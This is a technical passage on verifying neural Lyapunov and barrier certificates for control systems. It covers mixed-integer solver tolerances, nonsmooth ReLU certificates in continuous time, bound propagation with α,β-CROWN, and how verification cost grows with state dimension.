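In the discrete-time version of the running example, x′ = 0.5x + 0.25 tanh(x), the tanh term can be enclosed between linear bounds. For x in [0, 1], tanh(x) lies between 0.761x and x, so x′ lies between 0.690x and 0.75x. The mirror image holds for negative x. With V = |x|, the largest V(x′) the solver can choose is 0.75|x|, so V(x′) − 0.9V(x) is at most −0.15|x|. This proves that the true system satisfies V(x′) ≤ 0.9V(x). If the condition were V(x′) ≤ 0.7V(x), the solver would report x = 1 as the worst violation. That would be a false alarm because the true next state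 is 0.690, but smaller states such as 0.1 do violate the condition. Using more linear pieces to bound tanh makes the enclosure tighter but adds binary variables.

The mixed-integer solver was the bottleneck in Wu and colleagues' training loop, so they first searched for counterexamples by gradient ascent and called the solver only when that found none. They report the first automatically found controllers with a stability proof for a cart balancing a pole and for a simplified vertical take-off aircraft.

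Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024), in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, keep the fitted dynamics but build V from units that increase along every ray from the origin, so they don't need to check that V is positive. Training took 24% less time than with Dai and colleagues' design for the cart and pole, and about 90% less for a vehicle following a path. The proof still doesn't account for the error of the fitted dynamics.

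*Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) extends the approach to safety. It uses two programs to verify practical stability and safety together, and a third to enlarge the certified region. The review *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) still presents mixed-integer programs as a way to get rigorous guarantees. But Yarbrough and colleagues list them among earlier methods, which were followed by bound propagation with α,β-CROWN. They instead check each region using the exact nonlinear dynamics.

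### Solver tolerances

Rounding errors force solvers to accept points that slightly violate the constraints, as Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* explains. The documentation gives these defaults:

- Gurobi's *FeasibilityTol* lets each constraint be missed by 10⁻⁶, and users can lower this to 10⁻⁹ at most;
- Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* treats a variable as whole if it is within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number, again with a minimum of 10⁻⁹;
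- IBM's *integrality tolerance*, for the CPLEX solver, is also 10⁻⁵ by default and can be set to zero, though rounding may still leave small deviations.

The second of these causes larger errors when the bounds are loose. If d = 10⁻⁵ counts as 0, the constraint z ≤ ud lets a unit that should be off output up to 10⁻⁵ when u = 1, but up to 1 when u = 100,000. Such errors usually cause false alarms, because the network's true output is still among the permitted values.

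Discarding a branch that contains a real counterexample is worse, because the candidate then passes. AIMMS's *GUROBI General Feasibility*, a page from a maker of optimization software, warns that Gurobi may falsely report that a problem has no solution if the feasibility tolerance is too low. In Wu and colleagues' formulation, "no solution" counts as a proof, so a smaller tolerance does not make the result rigorous. These tolerances differ from dReal's δ, which cannot make dReal return unsat when the claim is false.

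## What changes for a ReLU certificate between discrete and continuous time?

In discrete time, the conditions compare values of a function, so the kinks of a ReLU network cause no difficulty. In continuous time, the conditions use the gradient, which doesn't exist at a kink. The kinks have zero volume, but a system can become unsafe at a single kink, so a continuous-time proof has to cover them too.

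### Values or gradients

The discrete-time decrease condition, V(g(x)) < V(x), needs no derivative, but it composes V with the dynamics g. If V has N activation regions, the state and the next state can lie in up to N² pairs of regions. If g is nonlinear, the set of states that g sends into a given region has curved borders. A discrete-time barrier check has to cover the whole safe set, whereas in continuous time it is enough to check the barrier's zero level set.

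A ReLU certificate V has a constant gradient w inside each activation region, so in continuous time V̇(x) = w·f(x) there. This is a weighted sum of the entries of f, however many layers the network has. For V = |x| and the running example, it is −0.5x + 0.25 tanh(x) when x > 0 and the negative of that when x < 0. But the gradient jumps at the border between two regions, and the formula does not determine which gradient to use there.

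For a fixed, continuous closed loop, the verifier can check each linear region together with its border, without a separate test for the borders. A short enough step from x in the direction f(x) stays inside one of the regions that meet at x, so V changes at the rate w·f(x), where w is the gradient of V in that region. If this rate is negative for every region that touches x, V decreases. The argument fails when the controller is not fixed and the condition only requires that a suitable input exist, as in a control barrier function.

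### A corner where two inputs conflict

Papers on ReLU barriers usually define the safe set by h(x) ≥ 0, where h = −B, and this section follows them. Consider

h = x₂ − |x₁|, with dx₁/dt = u and dx₂/dt = −0.5.

The safe set is a wedge that opens upwards from a corner at the origin. On the right-hand edge, the gradient of h is (−1, 1), so ḣ = −u − 0.5, and any u ≤ −0.5 keeps h from falling. On the left-hand edge, the gradient is (1, 1), so ḣ = u − 0.5, and any u ≥ 0.5 keeps h from falling. Both conditions apply at the corner, and no input meets both. A state at the corner leaves the wedge whatever the input, because x₂ keeps falling. Every trajectory eventually leaves, since x₂ reaches zero after 2x₂(0) time units at the latest.

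A check that goes region by region and picks a separate input for each would pass this invalid certificate. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (Kamaldar, 2026) makes this mistake in a remark. It first correctly requires one input to work for all the gradients at a state, then calls this equivalent to a condition that allows each piece its own input. The corner is a counterexample to that equivalence. The paper's safety filter does enforce all the nearly active constraints on one input, which is right as long as such an input exists.

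Random samples would almost certainly miss the corner, since it is a single point of the zero level. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) notes that a nonsmooth barrier is valid if its derivative condition holds "almost everywhere". This is correct if it means at almost every moment along each trajectory, but holding at almost every state is not enough. The same failure is easier to find in discrete time because, with a time step of T, every state in the wedge with x₂ < 0.5T leaves at the next step, and these states fill a triangle.

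Assigning ReLU a slope of 0 at its kink doesn't help, because the result then depends on how the function is written. If |x₁| is written as 2ReLU(x₁) − x₁, its slope at zero is −1. The gradient of h at the corner is then (1, 1), so u = 0.5 appears to work. Writing the same function as ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) gives a slope of 0, and the check fails. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier verifiers for relying on such a convention. Vertovec and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the slope of any ReLU that may switch take every value between 0 and 1. At the corner, the coefficient of u then ranges over an interval that includes zero, so the check correctly fails.

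### Tangent cones and generalized gradients

Two pieces of mathematics replace the gradient at a kink. The first describes the safe set directly. The tangent cone to a closed set S at a state x contains the directions v for which

lim inf dist(x + τv, S)/τ = 0 as τ shrinks to zero.

Roughly, a direction v is in the tangent cone if a short step along v leaves S by a distance that is negligible compared with the length of the step. Where the boundary is smooth and ∇h is not zero, the cone is the half-space ∇h·v ≥ 0. At the corner of the wedge, the cone is the wedge itself, v₂ ≥ |v₁|, which does not contain the velocity (u, −0.5) for any u.

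By Nagumo's theorem, S is forward invariant if and only if f(x) lies in the tangent cone at every boundary state. The theorem requires trajectories to be unique, which Lipschitz continuity of f guarantees. For example, dx/dt = √|x| has zero velocity at the boundary of the set x ≤ 0, which is in the cone, yet x = t²/4 is a trajectory that leaves the set from the boundary.

The second tool is the Clarke generalized gradient, which *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) uses for nonsmooth barriers. It is the set of all limits of gradients at nearby states, together with all their weighted averages. For the wedge, it contains every vector (s, 1) with s between −1 and 1. The Clarke condition requires one input u with

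ζ·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ 0

for every ζ in this set. It is enough to check the gradients of the regions that meet at x, because an average of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative.

With a free choice of input, the Clarke condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose we turn the wedge into a notch by setting h = x₂ + |x₁| and keep the same dynamics. The right-hand edge then needs u ≥ 0.5 and the left-hand edge needs u ≤ −0.5. No input satisfies both at the corner, so the Clarke condition fails. But with u = 0.5 the state slides down the right-hand edge and h stays at zero. The tangent-cone condition allows this because it only requires some direction that stays in the set.

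Any controller that uses this extra freedom here has to jump between −0.5 and 0.5 at the corner. Kamaldar adopts Filippov's definition of trajectories for discontinuous systems, which also allows the state to follow an average of the nearby velocities. The average with u = 0 moves the state straight down and out of the set.

For a fixed closed loop with a Lipschitz vector field, the two conditions are equivalent, and each is necessary and sufficient. Ren and colleagues cite a textbook theorem by Francis Clarke and others for this. In the notch, for example, a controller would need an input of at least 0.5 on one edge and at most −0.5 on the other. Points on the two edges can be arbitrarily close together, so a continuous controller fails near the corner under either condition.

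### Exact verification by listing regions

In their 2023 paper on ReLU barriers, Zhang and colleagues turn the tangent-cone condition into a finite list of problems. Each activation region is a polyhedron, so the cone at a kink is a union of pieces, one for each region that meets there. A velocity belongs to a region's piece if it points into the region (or along its border) and h does not fall in that direction. The candidate passes at x if some admissible input achieves this for at least one region. Their method has three steps:

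1. Divide the state space into small cubes and bound h on each. Keep a cube only if the bounds allow h to be zero in it.
2. In each remaining cube, use interval arithmetic to find the units that may switch, and list every combination of on and off. Linear programs discard the combinations whose region doesn't meet the zero level. Then find every group of regions that share a state on the zero level.
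3. For each region and each group, solve a nonlinear program that looks for a state where no admissible input works. Farkas' lemma replaces the search over inputs with multipliers.

The third step is often simple. If the inputs have no limits, only states with w·g(x) = 0 can fail inside a region, as for a smooth function. If g is also constant and w·g isn't zero, the region passes without any computation. If f is linear as well, a linear program can check the remaining regions. For a group of regions, it is enough to find one input that works for all their gradients, which is the Clarke condition.

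The method also checks for unsafe states on the zero level. This test alone would miss an unsafe area wholly inside the certified set, such as a small obstacle in the middle of a large disc. Ren and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the unsafe set is connected and checking that one unsafe state lies outside the certified set.

The experiments include Darboux (a polynomial benchmark without inputs), the aircraft mentioned earlier and a spacecraft approaching another. "Regions" is the number of regions that meet the zero level set.

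| System | States | Hidden units | Regions | Total time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 20 | 13 | 0.43 s | 0.36 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 512, 512 | 1,150 | 620 s | over 3 h |
| Aircraft | 3 | 128 | 5,695 | 185 s | over 6 h |
| Aircraft | 3 | 64, 64 | 6,545 | 11,749 s | over 6 h |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 32, 32, 32 | 207,405 | 13,906 s | not applicable |

dReal was slightly faster on the smallest network but did not finish on the larger ones. Listing the regions took far longer than checking them. For the aircraft with two layers of 64 units, it took 11,730 seconds, and the checks took 18.

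Whether the check is exact depends on the solver in the third step. Ren and colleagues point out that the proof holds only if the solver finds the global optimum of every program, which is hard to confirm.

### Training for fewer regions

Since the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of regions, *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trains the network to have fewer of them on the zero level. It groups nearby samples where h is close to zero into clusters, and adds a loss term that penalizes the average squared difference between the samples' on/off patterns within each cluster. An on/off pattern has no useful derivative, so the loss replaces each unit's state with a steep sigmoid of its input. Comparing samples only within a cluster avoids forcing the same pattern on the whole boundary.

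For a spacecraft network with four layers of eight units, the strongest penalty reduced the number of boundary regions from 6,371 to 627, and the certified set covered as much of the safe region as before. The reduction was smaller for the aircraft, where the count for a network with two layers of 16 units fell only from 116 to 98. For one aircraft network, the penalty reduced coverage by about 6%.

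SEEV also lists the regions differently. It picks a safe and an unsafe sample and bisects the line between them until it finds a region that meets the zero level. From there, it flips the activation of one unit at a time and uses linear programs to test whether the neighbouring region also meets the zero level. It repeats this from each new region until it finds no more. The search never visits cubes far from the boundary, but it follows only one connected piece of the zero level, so it has to start again for each piece if the initial or unsafe set has several.

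SEEV runs the checks that need the least computation first. Where regions meet, it starts by testing whether h rises with zero input in all of them. If the inputs have no limits, it also looks for an input whose coefficient has the same sign in every region, since a large enough value of that input then works for all of them. In the wedge, the coefficients of u are −1 and 1, so this test correctly fails. SEEV solves the exact nonlinear problem only when such tests fail, and its proof of correctness assumes that dReal solves it.

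| System | States | Layers × units | Regions | SEEV | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 × 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
| Aircraft | 3 | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 298.7 s |
| Eighth-order benchmark | 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 h |

The Darboux network had 15 boundary regions, compared with 1,150 for the same-sized network in the 2023 paper, so training may explain much of that speed-up. The aircraft networks with 128 units had similar numbers of regions in both papers, so their tenfold speed-up must come mainly from the faster verifier.

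### Proving or disproving a fixed closed loop

Ren and colleagues consider only systems without a free input, so they can use the equivalence of the two conditions. They call a region valid if the zero set of its affine formula passes through the region's interior or contains one of its full sides. Their theorem states that the set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant if and only if

w·f(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary state in every valid region, including the region's own border. The theorem assumes that h has no flat pieces at zero and that the safe set is the closure of its interior. These assumptions rule out a zero gradient in a valid region, so the condition need not be strict. The earlier counterexample with B = x³ worked only because its gradient vanished on the zero level.

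Regions can be checked individually rather than in groups. If six regions meet at a state, at most six tests are needed, even though the regions form 63 possible groups. The theorem still rules out the wedge, because a fixed controller has only one input at the corner, and that input must satisfy the conditions of both regions.

Because the condition is necessary, a single violation disproves the certificate. The method first minimizes w·f(x) over the boundary states of each valid region. Any state with a negative value is a counterexample, even if the solver finds only a local minimum. If the minimization finds no negative value and the system is nonlinear, dReal searches for a state with w·f(x) < 0. An unsat result in every region proves invariance, while a delta-sat result is inconclusive. For a linear system, linear programs are enough to prove or disprove invariance.

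The method reached a definite answer for all 24 networks in the experiments, proving 17 and disproving seven. The 2023 method proved five, all for the two-variable system Arch3, and otherwise returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. Some of the largest cases were:

| System | States | Hidden units | Valid regions | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 96, 96 | 348 | 774 s | disproved |
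| Complex | 3 | 96, 96 | 15,558 | 19,686 s | proved |
| Linear4d | 4 | 24, 24 | 11,522 | 22,571 s | disproved |
| Decay | 6 | 20 | 7,087 | 19,842 s | proved |
| Decay | 6 | 12, 12 | 7,728 | 31,113 s | disproved |

Listing the regions again took most of the time, and all but 13 seconds of the last run. SEEV processed 4,918 regions of a six-state network in a minute, so a faster search may be possible, although the networks and machines differ.

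Disproving a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe. In the Decay system, every state moves straight towards the origin. The initial states form a ball of radius 0.2 around the origin, so no trajectory leaves that ball, and the unsafe states are far away. Yet two of the four networks for this system failed.

### Inputs held between samples

A digital controller measures the state every T time units and holds its input constant in between. A continuous-time proof assumes that the input changes with the state at every moment, so it doesn't cover such a controller. For example, take dx/dt = u with the safe set x ≤ 1 and the barrier function h = 1 − x. The controller u = 10(1 − x) satisfies ḣ ≥ −10h at every state, and in continuous time x approaches 1 without crossing it. If the controller starts at x = 0 and updates only every 0.3 time units, it holds u = 10 for the whole first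 interval, and x reaches 3.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, add a margin to the condition at each sample. In the present notation, it becomes

ḣ ≥ −αh + lTΔ.

Here Δ is the highest speed of the state, and l bounds how steeply ḣ + αh varies with the state when the input is fixed. The state moves by at most TΔ before the next update, so ḣ + αh falls by at most the margin lTΔ and stays nonnegative. In the example, l = 10 and we take |u| ≤ 10. With T = 0.01, the margin is 1 and the controller has to stop the state at x = 0.9. With T = 0.3, the margin is 30, and at x = 0 no admissible input satisfies the condition.

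A bound on the second derivative gives a smaller margin. If ḣ can fall at a rate of at most η while the input is held, the condition

ḣ ≥ −γh/T + Tη/2, with 0 < γ ≤ 1,

also keeps h nonnegative between samples. Breeden and colleagues prove that this margin is at most half the first. In the example, ḣ is constant while the input is held, so η = 0 and the margin disappears. With γ = 1, the controller may move the state exactly to x = 1 by the next sample.

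These results require the gradient of h to be Lipschitz continuous, which rules out a ReLU network with kinks. A ReLU barrier instead needs a bound on how far h can fall between samples. If L is the largest gradient norm of h and M is the highest speed, h falls by at most LMT, so it stays nonnegative if h ≥ LMT at every sample. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) builds a similar margin into a condition that compares h at successive samples and uses no derivative of h. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a weaker guarantee that the state stays in a slightly larger set if the error from holding the input is small enough.

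A discrete-time proof covers only the states at the samples. The same bound also extends the proof to the states between them, by requiring a margin at each sample. Suppose the state circles the origin once per time unit, starting at (1, 0), and the safe set is x₁ ≥ 0. With T = 1, every sample is (1, 0), so the discrete-time condition holds, but the state passes through (−1, 0) halfway between samples. With h = x₁, L = 1 and M = 2π, the required margin is about 6.3, so the sample value of 1 correctly fails the stricter test.

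The map x + Tf(x), which the discrete version of the running example uses with T = 1, only approximates the true state at the next sample. If the acceleration of the state never exceeds A, the error after one step is at most AT²/2, so h at the next sample can be wrong by up to LAT²/2. The margin must be larger by this amount for a proof to cover the continuous system.

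## How does linear bound propagation check larger networks?

Linear bound propagation encloses the whole condition between two affine functions of the state. If the lower function is positive on a box, the condition holds at every state in it. If not, the verifier splits the box and tries again. Mixed-integer programs and region listing, by contrast, may have to work through very many on/off patterns of a ReLU network. Linear bound propagation, which α,β-CROWN implements, also handles tanh, sine and products directly.

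### From a condition to an affine bound

Suppose the verifier must prove F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. In discrete time, F could be 0.9V(x) − V(g(x)), which contains the controller, the dynamics and two copies of V. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues treat such an expression as a computation graph, a diagram whose nodes are elementary operations and whose edges carry their results. For ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, the operations are doubling, subtracting 1, applying ReLU and adding 3.

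The verifier looks for a vector a and a number b such that F(x) ≥ a·x + b throughout the box. The smallest value of this affine function has a closed form,

min(a₁l₁, a₁u₁) + … + min(a_n l_n, a_n u_n) + b,

where [lᵢ, uᵢ] is the range of the state variable xᵢ. If the result is positive, F is positive on the whole box.

To find a and b, the verifier replaces every nonlinear operation with an affine function below it and another above it. If the input z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, valid choices are

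- αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1;
- tanh(l) + m(z − l) ≤ tanh(z) ≤ tanh(u) − m(u − z), where m is the smaller of the slopes of tanh at l and u.

A mixed-integer solver's linear relaxation uses the same upper line for ReLU. The relaxation can keep both lower limits, 0 and z, but bound propagation must choose one line, which makes its bounds looser and much quicker to compute. The lines for tanh are valid because its slope never falls below m on the range, although well-chosen tangents are tighter. For positive inputs tanh is concave, so the chord between the endpoints lies below it and every tangent lies above. The reverse is true for negative inputs.

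For a product yz, the McCormick relaxation starts from the fact that y − l_y and z − l_z are never negative. Multiplying them out gives

yz ≥ l_z y + l_y z − l_y l_z.

In the same way, (u_y − y)(z − l_z) ≥ 0 gives

yz ≤ l_z y + u_y z − u_y l_z.

The remaining corners of the range give one more bound on each side, and any weighted average of two valid bounds is also valid.

### Two units by hand

Take F(x) = 1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1]. The verifier works backwards from the output. A lower bound on F needs the lower line for the first ReLU, which has a positive coefficient, and the upper line for the second, which has a negative one. The result is

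F(x) ≥ 1 + α(x + 0.5) − 0.5(x + 1).

With α = 1, the right side is 1 + 0.5x, which is at least 0.5. With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75 everywhere, compared with a true minimum of 1. With α = 0, the bound drops to 0 at x = 1 and proves nothing. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes, which the program can tune by gradient ascent on the final bound.

Plain interval arithmetic puts the first ReLU in [0, 1.5] and the second in [0, 1], so F lies in [0, 2.5]. This does not prove F > 0. However, F = 0 would require x ≤ −0.5 in the first unit and x = 1 in the second. The affine bound rules this out because it keeps both units in terms of the same x.

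In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes the lines for each layer in turn until only x is left. It first needs the input range of every inner unit, which it can get by running the same procedure on the part of the graph before that unit. Li and colleagues say one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

The running example contains a product. To bound V̇(x) = −x² + 0.5x tanh(x) from above on [0.5, 1], the verifier can replace x² with its tangent at 0.75, tanh(x) with its tangent there, and the product with the McCormick upper bound. This gives

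V̇(x) ≤ 0.425 − 0.971x,

which is at most −0.060. The box closes without a split, whereas plain interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 0.131. On [0.1, 1], repeated halving closes the region with four boxes instead of nine. For smooth functions, the error of the affine bounds shrinks with the square of the box's width, but the error of plain interval arithmetic shrinks only in proportion to the width. As before, a box that touches the origin never closes.

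Some looseness comes from enclosing x tanh(x) in two steps. Bound propagation does this because it has relaxations only for a fixed library of operations and builds everything else from them. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) encloses a function of several variables directly and passes the affine bounds to the propagation, to check whether a neural controller reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states within a fixed number of steps. In the running example, bounding x tanh(x) directly by its chord on [0.5, 1] would lower the bound on V̇ from −0.060 to −0.072.

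### Splitting boxes in batches

Before computing any bounds, α,β-CROWN usually searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent. It starts from many states, moves each in the direction that lowers F, and returns any state that leaves the box to the inside. If F reaches zero or below, the candidate has failed. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that F is positive throughout the box, because a violation may be as narrow as the tent-shaped spike from the first section, and the gradient outside the spike doesn't guide the search toward it.

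Next comes a single pass of bound propagation on the whole box. If the bound isn't positive, the program starts branch-and-bound:

1. Take a batch of boxes from the list of unsettled ones.
2. Compute a lower bound for F on each, and discard the boxes where it is positive.
3. Search the others for counterexamples, split them in two and return the halves to the list.

The candidate passes when the list is empty. In the two-unit example, one split at x = 0 is enough to find the exact minimum. On [−1, 0] the second ReLU is off and F is at least 1, while on [0, 1] both units are on and F is exactly 1.5.

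Step 2 applies the same sequence of matrix operations to every box, with different numbers, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of boxes at the same time. SMT solvers are harder to run on GPUs.

The program can always split a box along its longest side, but it often does better to split the variable with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), which is the one that contributes most to the variation of the affine bound. For example, if the bound is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ + b on a box that is 1 wide in x₁ and 10 wide in x₂, the contributions are 3 and 1, so the program splits x₁ even though that side is shorter.

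Another option is to keep the box and split on a ReLU, with one branch for "on" and one for "off". Akinwande and colleagues explain that ordinary propagation cannot carry the added constraint backwards. The β in the program's name is a multiplier that includes this constraint in the bound. Suppose the affine lower bound on [−1, 1] is x + 0.5, with minimum −0.5, and the branch assumes x ≥ 0. Subtracting βx with β ≥ 0 can only lower the bound where the branch applies, so x + 0.5 − βx is still valid there. With β = 1, it equals 0.5 on the whole box, which is enough to verify the branch.

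### "And", "or" and implications

The verifier has proved "F₁ > 0 or F₂ > 0" on a box once it finds a positive lower bound for F₁ or for F₂ over the whole box. For "and", it proves each part separately, and the parts may need different splits. Implications can be rewritten with "or", so they need no separate treatment.

Mixed conditions first have to be rewritten as an "and" of "or"s. The discrete-time stability condition had the form "(V decreases and the next state is in D) or V(x) ≥ ρ". It becomes

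(V decreases or V(x) ≥ ρ) and (the next state is in D or V(x) ≥ ρ).

With n state variables, "the next state is in D" is itself 2n inequalities, so the verifier has 2n + 1 conditions to prove.

The alternatives need some overlap because the verifier must establish that at least one of them holds throughout each box. For example, "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0" is true for every x, but neither alternative holds throughout a box with zero in its interior, so the verifier finishes only if a split falls exactly at zero. With "x > −0.1 or x < 0.1", at least one alternative holds throughout any box narrower than 0.2. The continuous-time condition requires V̇ < 0 wherever c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. If this is true, then by continuity V̇ < 0 also holds slightly beyond both levels, which provides the overlap as long as the band doesn't touch the edge of the region where V̇ is defined.

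### The gradient in continuous time

The Lie derivative contains the gradient of V, so the verifier extends the computation graph with nodes that compute this gradient by the chain rule. It can then bound these nodes like any others. For a tanh network, the new nodes include the derivative of tanh, 1 − tanh²(z), which is a bell-shaped function of z.

The program could already bound this slope by combining its relaxations of tanh and the square, but the result was loose. Li and colleagues (2025) therefore derive bounding lines for the bell curve itself. The curve is concave between its inflection points, at about ±0.66, and convex outside them. On a range within one of these parts, the chord bounds the curve on one side and a tangent bounds it on the other. On a range that crosses an inflection point, the lines are chords or tangents depending on where the endpoints lie.

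For example, the curve is convex on [0.7, 1.5]. With tangents taken at the midpoints, the gap at z = 1.1 is 0.049 for the direct lines and 0.092 for the combined relaxations.

The products are harder to tighten. Each additional layer multiplies more slopes together, and the Lie derivative multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding entry of the vector field. The error of the McCormick lower bound on a product yz is (y − l_y)(z − l_z), which can be as large as the product of the two ranges' widths. Li and colleagues attribute their difficulty verifying systems with six or more states to these multiplications.

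### Control barrier functions

Vertovec and colleagues apply the same approach to control barrier functions with smooth activations. They bound the gradient by starting at the last layer and multiplying in one earlier layer at a time. They bound each product with the average of the two McCormick bounds, which halves the worst-case error of using only one. They bound the dynamics with a first-order Taylor expansion around a point in the region, plus a bound on the remainder.

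The method uses simplices instead of boxes as its regions, and each split cuts a simplex's longest edge. An affine function on a simplex takes its minimum at one of the n + 1 corners, so evaluating the bound is still easy. The method uses simplices because the barrier condition couples several state variables, which makes splits along the coordinate axes less effective. It can also disprove a candidate without a gradient search. If the upper bound on the derivative condition is negative at a state inside the certified set, that state is a counterexample.

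Two formulas in the paper are unsound as printed. For tanh on a range with l < 0 < u, the lower line has the slope of tanh at l. On [−0.5, 2], this line reaches 1.50 at z = 2, where tanh is 0.96. The formula for the control term multiplies the lower bound on an input's coefficient by both limits of the input, but a negative limit requires the upper bound. If the coefficient and the input both range over [−1, 1], the formula gives a guaranteed contribution of 1, although the contribution is zero when the coefficient is zero. The wedge-shaped safe set from the previous section could pass at its corner with this formula, but it correctly fails with the right bound. The reported proofs are therefore valid only if the software uses corrected versions of both formulas.

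### How the method differs from dReal

dReal and α,β-CROWN both split boxes and discard those that cannot contain a counterexample. dReal encloses expressions in intervals and uses the constraints to prune boxes, while α,β-CROWN bounds expressions with affine functions of the state. These affine bounds can also prune boxes. In the running example, the bound on V̇ over [0.1, 0.325] is positive only for x below about 0.136, so any counterexample in that interval must be below that value. An extension called Clip-and-Verify uses such affine constraints to shrink boxes.

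When α,β-CROWN reports a candidate as falsified, it has found a state that violates the condition, and the user can confirm the violation by evaluating F there. A delta-sat answer from dReal, by contrast, may be a false alarm.

dReal always stops on a bounded region, at least in theory. Li and colleagues state that the affine bounds are sound, but they give no matching termination theorem, and their program returns an inconclusive result when its time runs out. They call the branch-and-bound stage "complete", which is true only with some conditions. Let m be the smallest value of F on the region, and suppose that the gap between F and its bounds vanishes as boxes shrink. If m > 0, every box eventually closes. If m < 0, the violations fill a small region, and testing the centre of every box eventually finds one. If m = 0, the splitting may go on forever.

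In this last case dReal would return an inconclusive delta-sat, so with either program the user has to change the query, for example by leaving out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The first stability example in Li and colleagues' tutorial instead checks only that V(g(x)) − 0.9V(x) < 10⁻⁶, which changes the property being proved. The program also accepts dReal scripts, including the tolerance δ, once the user changes one import line, but this does not mean dReal's theorem applies to its results.

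A branch-and-bound verifier can also work to a tolerance. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a check to a prescribed accuracy δ outside an excluded set. The check uses bounds on second derivatives, which limit how far a function can depart from its tangent and so also give a tighter enclosure than plain intervals on small boxes.

### Training for the verifier

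A valid candidate can still need a huge number of boxes if its margins are thin or its bounds are loose. Unlike training on counterexamples, certified training addresses loose bounds by including the verifier's bound in the loss. This works because the bound is computed with ordinary matrix operations and so has a gradient with respect to the network's weights. The program divides the region into boxes and penalizes each one by the amount its lower bound falls below zero. If training cannot raise a box's bound above zero, the program splits that box. Li and colleagues report that a two-dimensional quadrotor model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

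Kranzlmüller and colleagues use a training method in which a loss of zero is itself the proof. They enclose sets of states in zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points formed by adding a weighted sum of fixed vectors to a centre, with every weight between −1 and 1. The input and output sets share some of these weights, which preserves the dependence on x much as an affine bound does. At every training step, the program splits the state space, discards the parts where B cannot be zero, and bounds the Lie derivative on the rest.

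The proof depends on how tightly these sets enclose the zero level. For a two-variable system with an exponential term, none of ten training runs with the deepest network succeeded when the program used one round of splitting. With two rounds and the same number of splits in each, nine succeeded.

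## How does the cost grow with state dimension and network size?

A verifier's running time is roughly the number of boxes or regions it has to process, multiplied by the time it spends on each. Vertovec and colleagues identify the number of state variables and the size of the network as two bottlenecks. Running time also depends on the dynamics and on the margin by which the condition holds. The fastest published checks take a few seconds for systems with two state variables, but one check of a system with four took most of a day. Splitting a system into weakly coupled parts has extended verification to 20 variables.

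### Counting boxes

In the running example, plain interval arithmetic proves V̇ < 0 on a box [a, b] with a > 0 whenever b is at most √2 times a. To cover [r, 1] with the fewest boxes, each box should be as wide as this condition allows, which puts the endpoints at r, √2r, 2r and so on. N boxes reach 2^(N/2)r, so covering [r, 1] takes about 2 log₂(1/r) boxes. That is 7 boxes for r = 0.1, 14 for r = 0.01 and 40 for r = 10⁻⁶. A uniform grid has to use the width needed at r, about 0.41r, everywhere, so it takes 22, 240 and 2.4 million boxes for the same three values of r.

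A uniform grid that divides the range of each of n state variables into k intervals has kⁿ boxes. For k = 10, that is 100 boxes for two variables, a million for six and 10¹² for twelve. At a million boxes per second, checking the whole grid would take 12 days for twelve variables and three million years for twenty.

Adaptive splitting removes only part of this growth. Suppose the system is n independent copies of the running example, with V equal to the sum of the squares. We can divide the region into shells, each reaching from a distance ρ to 2ρ from the origin, where distance is the largest absolute coordinate. Only log₂(1/r) shells are needed, so a smaller excluded neighbourhood adds few boxes. But each shell still has n dimensions. If its cells have width ρ/m, interval arithmetic verifies all of them once m ≥ 1 + √(2n), and the shell has (4m)ⁿ − (2m)ⁿ cells. With the smallest whole number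 m that meets this bound, that is 108 cells for two variables and 63 million for six.

Splitting helps much more if the condition depends mainly on a few variables. When only two of six variables matter, the verifier can leave the other four unsplit and needs about k² boxes. Splitting helps less when the difficult states form a surface. The zero level of a barrier function has n − 1 dimensions, so on the order of kⁿ⁻¹ boxes remain even after the verifier discards every box away from it.

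### Thin margins

Suppose V̇ ≤ −s throughout an n-dimensional region of side L, and the verifier's upper bound on V̇ over a box of width w is too high by at most Cw. The verifier can then prove V̇ < 0 on any box with w < s/C, so the region needs up to about (CL/s)ⁿ boxes. If the error is at most Cw² instead, as for affine bounds on smooth functions, it needs up to about (L√(C/s))ⁿ. With six state variables, reducing s tenfold multiplies the first box count by a million and the second by a thousand. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* makes the same case for bounds based on derivatives, which take slightly longer per box but need far fewer boxes.

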